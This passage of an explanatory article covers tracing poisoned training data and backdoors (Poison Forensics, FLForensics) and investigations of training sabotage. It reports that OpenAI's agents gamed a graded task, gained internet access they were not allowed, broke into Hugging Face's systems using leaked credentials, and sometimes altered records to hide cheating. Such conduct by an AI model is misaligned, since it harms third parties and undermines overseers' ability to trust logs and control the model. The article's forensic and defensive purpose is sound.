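| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
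| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The new method's precision is never below 98.4%, and its recall is never below 96.8%. Shan and colleagues also adapted four existing defences for this task. Two did fairly well on the BadNet and Trojan attacks, with at least 91% precision, but the better of the two reached only 43% on the physical backdoor and 2% on the malware. The other two, tested on Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, never exceeded 58%. Most of the physical-backdoor examples that the new method missed seem to have been harmless. Removing them from the attack lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

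### Assumptions and weak points

The method requires the model, the training code, the exact input the model got wrong and the complete training data, so a team that has deleted its old data can't use it. It also assumes that the attacker poisoned at most half the dataset and had no access to the rest of the training pipeline, so it doesn't cover attackers who edited the training code.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the method. Disguising poisoned examples as ordinary ones mostly weakened the attack. In the face-recognition test, its success rate fell to 28% while precision and recall stayed near 96%. The paper reports that no countermeasure reduced precision or recall by as much as 4%, but this looks too optimistic. In one of their tests, attackers added harmless examples to blur the boundary between the clusters, and precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, although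 the attack then worked only 21% of the time.

None of the six attacks changes only the labels, so it is uncertain how well the method would trace the FLIP attack, in which the training images never contain the trigger. The three false-label attacks also poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 3% in the FLIP experiments and 0.7% in the truck experiment.

A wrong answer may not come from poisoning. Ordinary errors and inputs crafted to fool a clean model tend to depend on the training data as a whole, so forgetting either large cluster should affect them. If the first round can't clear either cluster, the method rules out poisoning. It did this correctly for every ordinary error and crafted input in the tests.

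The result is a list of examples, and the team still needs provenance records to find out where they came from. With 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a method with 98.9% recall and 99.5% precision flags about 4,970 images, of which 25 are clean. If 20 honest suppliers provided the clean data in equal amounts, each would have about one flagged image. The team therefore has very good reason to suspect a supplier with several thousand flagged images, but no reason to suspect one with a single flagged image. With influence functions at 69% precision and recall, the list would include about 1,550 clean images, or nearly 80 per honest supplier.

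Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could stage a "false flag", a wrong answer designed to make the method blame an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

### Tracing contributors whose data stays private

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own private data and returns only the changes to the parameters. Poison Forensics can't be used here because it needs to examine the training data, which never leaves the clients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLForensics, a method that traces a wrong answer to clients instead of training examples.

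During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates from some of the rounds. When someone later finds an input x that the model wrongly classifies as y, the server scores each client i:

s_i = −Σ α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t,i

Here w_t is the shared model in round t, g_t,i is the client's update, α_t is the learning rate, and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the wrong answer less likely, so a client scores highly if its updates pushed the model towards that answer.

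An honest client with many examples of class y can also get a high score, because it too pushes the model towards y. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, s′, using the same label y but a different input, which can be random noise. The honest client scores highly on both inputs, while an attacker scores highly mainly on the targeted one.

Suppose a model labels a certain car as a truck, and the clients form three equally large groups with these average scores:

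| Group | s (the misclassified car) | s′ (random input labelled "truck") | s′ / s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.2 | Not needed |

The method excludes group C because its average s is negative. For the other two groups, it divides total s′ by total s, which gives 10 / 14, or 0.71, and flags any group whose own ratio is no higher. It flags A and clears B, whose clients probably just have a lot of truck examples.

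Jia and colleagues prove that, under a formal definition of poisoning, the two scores separate attackers from honest clients. They report accurate tracing on five datasets, including against attackers who tried to evade the method. They also found that Poison Forensics performs worse when some classes are much more common than others, as they usually are in real data.

Once any group has a positive score, the rule always flags at least one group, even if no attack caused the wrong answer. This happens because the threshold is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group must fall at or below it. The server therefore has to establish that there was an attack before it runs this step, and Jia and colleagues describe a way to adapt their scores to do this.

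Saving the updates also takes space, because each one is as large as the model. With a 100-megabyte model, 100 clients and 50 saved rounds, the server would need 500 gigabytes.

### Language models

Running Poison Forensics on a large language model would take a lot of computation. Calculating the last-layer changes alone would require passing the entire training text through the model again, which takes roughly a third as much computation as the original training, and the unlearning tests would add to that.

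Starting with saved checkpoints takes less work. If a team has 100 checkpoints and the bad behaviour persists once it appears, the team can test the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, to find the first affected checkpoint in about seven tests. The poisoned text must have entered the training data before that point, though not necessarily just before it, since a backdoor may require a few hundred documents for a model to learn it. If the team knows the trigger, it can then search the earlier text for it.

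Recent investigations at AI companies have mostly relied on people and other models reading the training data. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' actions and reasoning during training and testing. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it. The automatic grader rewarded the copy, which reinforced the cheating.

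This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than an unlearning test would provide, because it shows that training rewarded cheating but not how the model would have behaved without those rewards. Testing that would require retraining the model without the rewards, or making it forget the rewarded examples, and then running the same tests.

A search for the training examples that caused a problem can also fail because the cause is missing data. For instance, Anthropic left a finetuning dataset out of Claude Opus 4's training. No traceback method could have flagged the examples in that dataset, since the model was never trained on them.

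### A disputed case at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said the tampering affected a research project but no official ones. It called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and more than 8,000 affected processors "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024).

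The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied responsibility. ByteDance insiders said he blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours, according to a July 2026 report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*.

*字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that the court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his internship wages for breach of contract. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian agreed that he should pay. He said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or stall a fellow intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but denied that this was poisoning. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal court had not ruled by mid-October.

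On the day of the podcast, former colleagues published a much more serious account. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅) summarises their technical claims in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). One is that someone doubled the size of each training step while the logs kept showing normal values. Another is that altered code shuffled the training data in an order based on the current time, when the order should have been fixed so that engineers could replay a failure. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly responded to the details.

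None of the alleged changes would have affected the label counts. If the claim about shuffling is true, that change would also have defeated the kind of rerun that settled the invented case. A team can reduce this risk by recording the actual data order and a hash of the running code for every job, in a log that the people running the jobs can't edit. The log could also help settle a dispute about whether interference lasted ten days or more than four months.

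### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into the systems that process datasets on its platform. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explained that a language model had helped to sort security alerts and that a combination of alerts had revealed the break-in. The company concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it didn't know whose. OpenAI found out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers.

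| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | OpenAI's agents probe an internal service during training, and some gain internet access they shouldn't have. Around 26 May, a team notices part of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to a cybersecurity test. They decide not to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service. It takes the service offline and preserves its storage. |
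| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 9–13 July | The agents act against Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation. |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The earlier entries in the table come from OpenAI's August report, in which the company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI has no evidence that the internet access on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. But its staff had investigated the same service twice before the tests resumed, and the leaders of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

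OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source faster together than either could have alone. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its logs. If OpenAI had deleted the files before examining them, the companies would have found it harder to match their evidence.

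Hugging Face dated the intrusion by recovering about 17,600 actions and comparing them with its platform logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, in which the first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Language models did much of the reading, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises others to have such a model ready before they need one.

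Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. When it disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. It didn't explain in the disclosure how it had checked the public datasets. If every file matched a hash from before 9 July, that would be strong evidence that the datasets were unaltered. A lack of suspicious writes in the logs would be weaker evidence, since intruders sometimes alter logs. OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or change records of their own work to hide cheating.

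Outside reviewers can help when a company investigates itself. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for a separate analysis, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded both the warnings in May and June and the response after 13 July.

### Credentials and people

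The credentials in an access log may not identify the person or program responsible, as the Hugging Face case shows. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face customers had accidentally exposed online, so the agents' actions would have appeared under those customers' names even though the customers weren't involved. Inside OpenAI, many jobs shared one credential for the package service, which made it harder to tell the agents apart.

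In the invented tampering case, suppose the service account's key is on a server that nine engineers can use, and one engineer's account logged in at 02:05, eight minutes before the suspicious write. The engineer, a thief with the engineer's password, or an AI agent working under the engineer's name may have changed the labels. If half of such attacks involve stolen or borrowed credentials, there is an even chance that the engineer is innocent. The team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same password, such as which laptop connected, whether someone touched a physical security key, and what the engineer's agents were doing.

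Even when investigators know who was responsible, a log may not show why they acted. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on a Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of his company's data, including material for training AI models. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. The engineer said he had thought the data was no longer needed, but prosecutors found messages about secretly using the company's computers to run an acquaintance's model. They concluded that he had wanted to free up space. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

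A falsely accused person can lose their job and reputation. The accusation also helps the real attacker, who keeps their access while the team investigates the wrong person. Colleagues who have seen an honest mistake treated as sabotage will be slower to report their own mistakes, and those reports are the team's easiest way to find faults.

The team can ask the account's owner for an explanation before drawing conclusions. Someone who doesn't work with the owner should review the evidence. Written findings should attribute actions to the account, as in "the account wrote 104 labels", unless separate evidence ties them to a person. Findings change as an investigation continues. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues for dated corrections, which preserve what each organisation knew at the time and why its version of events changed.

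Judging intent requires the same care. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

The remedy depends on the cause. If the world has changed, the new labels are correct, and the team should keep them, update its baseline and perhaps retrain the model. If the cause is a fault or an attack, the team should first quarantine the suspect data, keeping it but preventing any training run from using it. Deleting the data would destroy evidence and might throw away good examples.

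How much data to quarantine also depends on the cause. In the faulty-job case, the team knows which 104 labels are wrong and can correct them the same day. It should also rerun any other imports from the upgraded tool. In the tampering case, the 104 labels are only the ones the team has found. Everything the stolen credential has written since its earliest suspicious use is in doubt, including changes too small to set off an alarm.

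Rollback means returning to the last version the team trusts. For labels, that is the last signed version from before the change, plus any later additions that pass inspection. For a deployed model, it is an earlier model trained on clean data, which may be less capable but which the team can deploy immediately.

Not every bad label justifies retraining. If the project collects 540 trucks a day, 104 mislabelled ones are about 0.05% of a year's total, and a team that retrains monthly could reasonably correct them and wait for the next run. That reasoning doesn't apply to tampering, because an attacker may need only a few well-chosen labels. In this case the attacker chose almost every night-time truck from one day.

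A saved checkpoint can reduce the amount of retraining. If a run has 100,000 steps and the first bad example appeared at step 41,200, the team can restart from a checkpoint at step 40,000 and repeat only 60% of the steps. This saves little when the model passes through the data many times, because the bad examples will usually have appeared early in the first pass. In federated learning, the FedRecover method can restore a clean model without restarting training, according to Jia and colleagues.

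Unlearning also takes less compute than retraining, but it is riskier as a permanent repair. Shan and colleagues used it to test which examples caused a wrong answer. A model that no longer gives that answer to one input might still respond to a slightly different version of the trigger. Retraining on corrected data is safer if the team has enough compute. After either repair, the team should measure the attack success rate again, because part of a backdoor can survive, as it did in Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat test.

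Finally, the team has to find every model that learned from the bad data, including models trained from an affected checkpoint or on an affected model's answers. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that every job using the research model behind most of the intrusion, or a model derived from it, had shut down. It stopped all work on those models on 25 July, but on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint that the earlier sweep had missed.
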